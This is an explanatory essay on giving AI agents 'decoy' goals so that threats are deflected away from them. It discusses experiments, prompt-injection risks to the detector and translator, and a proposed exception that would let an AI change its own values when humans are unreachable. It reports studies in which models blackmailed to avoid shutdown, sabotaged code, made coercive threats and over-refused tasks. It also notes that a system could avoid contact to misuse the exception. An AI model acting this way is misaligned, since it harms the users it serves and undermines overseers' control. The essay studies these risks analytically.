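Fine-tuning came closest to the target behaviour, with the three-step method just behind and the prompt much worse. This ranking held for all the language models tested. The researchers also looked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn although nobody had made a threat:

| Method | Match between decoy and original threats | Response to original threats | Typical change when there is no threat |
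|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, answer only | Poor | Changed | More than 10 points |
| Prompt, reasoning before the answer | Poor | Changed | A little over 5 points |
| Three steps | Close | No detectable change | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | No detectable change | About 9 points |

In 266 of the scenarios without threats, someone planned to burn the money on purpose, often as performance art. In the other 950, the fire was an accident. Some scenarios used the word "threat" in another sense, as when a bush fire threatens a house full of cash. The three-step method should not affect any of these scenarios, because the model receives the original message unless the detector finds a threat to burn money, so any real change must come from false alarms.

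The figures in the last column are square roots of average squared changes, so a few large changes can produce the same figure as many small ones. A change of 9 points could mean that the model shifted by 9 points in every scenario, or that about ten of the 1,216 answers reversed completely while the rest stayed the same. The ten reversals would probably worry an owner more, since the agent might spend heavily to stop a harmless art show.

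The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's scores. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall, because it nearly matched fine-tuning on threats and interfered less with other behaviour.

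It failed with GPT-3.5, however, which refused to rewrite the threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced results. The refusals may be a side effect of safety training, since the translation step asks a model to turn a harmless threat into a harmful one. Developers who train models not to write threats could accidentally disable this kind of decoy.

### What a small mismatch would do

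The researchers' score treats giving in too often and too rarely as equally bad, but the two errors would affect a threatener very differently. Suppose again that the target gives in to 60% of original threats for 10, and that the threatener would lose 10 by carrying out either kind of threat. The original threat is then worth 2 to the threatener. If the target gives in to only 57% of decoy threats, a decoy threat is worth 1.4, and a well-informed threatener will go back to the original. For the decoy threat to be worth as much as the original, the threatener would have to lose no more than about 8.6 by carrying it out. If the target gave in to only 50% of decoy threats, that limit would drop to 6.

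If the target instead gives in to 63% of decoy threats, the threatener prefers the decoy. The target gives up an extra 0.3 on average but avoids an expected loss of 40 from executed threats. Developers who can't get an exact match should therefore aim slightly too high. The discount in DiGiovanni's concession-equivalence rule has the same purpose. Aiming much too high would make threats more profitable and so more common.

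### What the experiment left out

No threatener took part, so the researchers didn't test whether anyone would choose to burn money instead of spreading rumours. The models they tested were from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than those available in late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models.

Translation was fairly easy in these scenarios because they generally indicated what harm the threatener could otherwise have done and what it would have cost. A real extortionist who threatens to burn $500,000 may not mention the alternative, and the harm that $500,000 could do depends heavily on who spends it.

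The models could also only give in or refuse. A business owner facing hostile advertisements could run his own, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the equivalent response to burning money isn't clear. If the agent ignored the decoy threat because there was nothing to counter, threateners would learn that threats to burn money worked less well.

A yes-or-no answer may be a poor guide to what an agent does over a longer task. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) compared five models' stated preferences between various entities with their later behavior. All five gave donation advice that matched their preferences, but none showed a significant effect of those preferences on agentic tasks. The preferences came from ordinary training rather than a deliberately added goal, so the result may not apply to decoy goals. It is still a reason to test decoys in negotiations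 where the agent controls a budget and has to act on its answer.

Real threateners would also try to exploit the method. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models bargaining for users against counterparts who applied different kinds of pressure. Planted instructions in the counterpart's messages raised the breach rate by 16 percentage points, while urgency and appeals to authority made no detectable difference. The three-step method could be vulnerable to the same attack, because the detector and translator both read text that the threatener wrote. ScamCo might burn $10 and include an instruction to rewrite this as the destruction of David's restaurant. The detection prompt tells the model to disregard other instructions in the message, but the experiment included no attackers who tried to get around this.

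### How newer models respond to threats

Experiments from 2026 show how much the behaviour a decoy has to copy varies between models. In one test from *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. One agent had instructions to get its preferred slot by making threats, and tools to carry them out.

| Instructions to the first agent | Got its preferred slot | No meeting arranged |
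|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | Not comparable |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Threaten | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Threats almost eliminated compromise, since fewer than 2% of those negotiations ended with any other slot. They improved the threatener's average result in 9 of the 18 pairings of models and worsened it in 7. Most of the failures involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. It tended to offer a compromise, and the threatener held out for more. The negotiations with threats had a limit of eight turns instead of twelve, so some of the failed ones might have succeeded with more turns.

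A decoy wouldn't have saved those meetings. It only makes the threatened act harmless, and the users lost out because their agents failed to agree. Renegotiation programs, which DiGiovanni and colleagues also illustrated with two assistants arranging a meeting, would suit this problem better. The test also shows that yes-or-no answers are too simple, because to give Claude Sonnet 4.6 a decoy, its developers would have to make it offer the same compromises under a decoy threat as under an original one.

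Threats between models failed even more often in the simulated nuclear crises that Payne (2026) describes in *AI Arms and Influence*. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 77 (27%) of 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". They might sometimes have de-escalated anyway, so this doesn't show how much the threats achieved. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to back them up with action. Claude made only 34 and was more consistent, but its threats were followed by de-escalation about equally often, 29% of the time compared with 27%. Claude made too few threats for this comparison to show whether following through makes a model's threats more effective.

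If AI systems refuse most threats, decoys could prevent a lot of harm, but only if threateners carry out their threats. GPT-5.2 rarely did so in these simulations, so a decoy would prevent little harm from a threatener like it.

Models also differ in how willing they are to threaten. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* put models in charge of a subordinate AI that refused to do a task. Anthropic's models didn't make threats, while all the models from other developers did. Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern across all their settings. Two Claude models that they told to use coercion made threats in only 21 of 4,461 runs.

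This restraint may be recent. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested older models in a simulation where they could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs, and the four other models in the main comparison did so in 79% to 95%. To test deflection with AI threateners, researchers will have to use models that make threats, and check whether the results hold as new versions appear.

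The scheduling test would be a convenient place to start. Researchers could let the threatening agent choose between filing a damaging report about the target's user and destroying some of its own budget. They could then see how its choice changed when the target used the three-step method.

### When developers forbid a system to change its values

Even if decoy goals work, developers might rule them out by accident. DiGiovanni warns that a ban on changing values without human approval would stop an AI system from adopting a decoy goal after a war that left no humans to approve it. The surviving system might still be trying to protect something people valued, and rivals could threaten that.

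The ban doesn't affect every kind of decoy. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but the three-step method only changes the text the model receives. An agent that follows DiGiovanni's rule about concessions doesn't need a new goal either.

But developers might also reasonably forbid a system from installing its own translator, because software that rewrites a message before the model reads it could turn an order to shut down into something else. The three-step method is much safer if the owner installs and controls the translator.

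The 2026 experiment offers little evidence on whether adding a decoy makes a model more willing to change its values in other ways. The researchers checked whether the models' opinions shifted on subjects including power, manipulation and changes to their own goals, and found little or no effect from the three-step method or fine-tuning. But the models refused so many questions that only 197 statements were usable, and only three of those were about resisting changes to goals.

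### Whether to make an exception

DiGiovanni's exception would apply only if the new value is a decoy goal and the AI system cannot consult humans. He expects the exception to add very little risk of the system acting on bad goals. The two conditions are narrow, but the system would have to judge both itself, when nobody could correct it.

A system might be wrong about whether it can reach anyone, or an attacker might cut its connection to make the exception for decoys apply. A system that wanted to change its values for other reasons could also avoid contact and describe the change as a decoy. In Anthropic's 2025 simulations, models acknowledged the ethical constraints on what they were doing and went ahead anyway. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes newer failures in simulated high-stakes work, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These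 findings are a reason not to rely on a model's own account of why the exception applies, though they don't show that a model would abuse it.

An honest system could also choose a bad decoy. The decoy would have to be harmless, and other systems would have to believe in it and find it about as attractive to threaten as the real goal. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. Future systems may be much better at it, but developers would be writing the exception before they knew whether that was true.

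If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the situation DiGiovanni describes will arise, and a decoy would then prevent a disaster half the time, the exception is worthwhile only if it adds less than a one in 2,000 chance of an equally bad misuse. Nobody can estimate these numbers well. But the benefit depends on a rare catastrophe, whereas misuse could happen whenever a system believes it is cut off. If developers also applied the exception to negotiations that moved too fast for humans to follow, it would be useful more often, but there would also be more opportunities to abuse it.

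Developers could avoid most of this risk by choosing and testing a decoy themselves and including it before the system makes any bargaining commitments. The system would then never need to change its values without permission. But a decoy chosen years earlier may no longer suit the threats the system faces. Developers could reduce this problem by also approving a rule for picking a decoy to suit the circumstances, as Baumann suggests.

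*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) also sets out how DiGiovanni plans to test whether models make commitments that would prevent them from using decoys later. Similar tests could show how risky the exception is. Researchers could give a model the ban and the exception, then present cases where the exception almost applies, such as when humans are slow to answer but still reachable, or when the proposed new goal resembles a decoy but would give the system more power. If models often used the exception in such cases, developers would have good reason to leave it out and approve a decoy beforehand.
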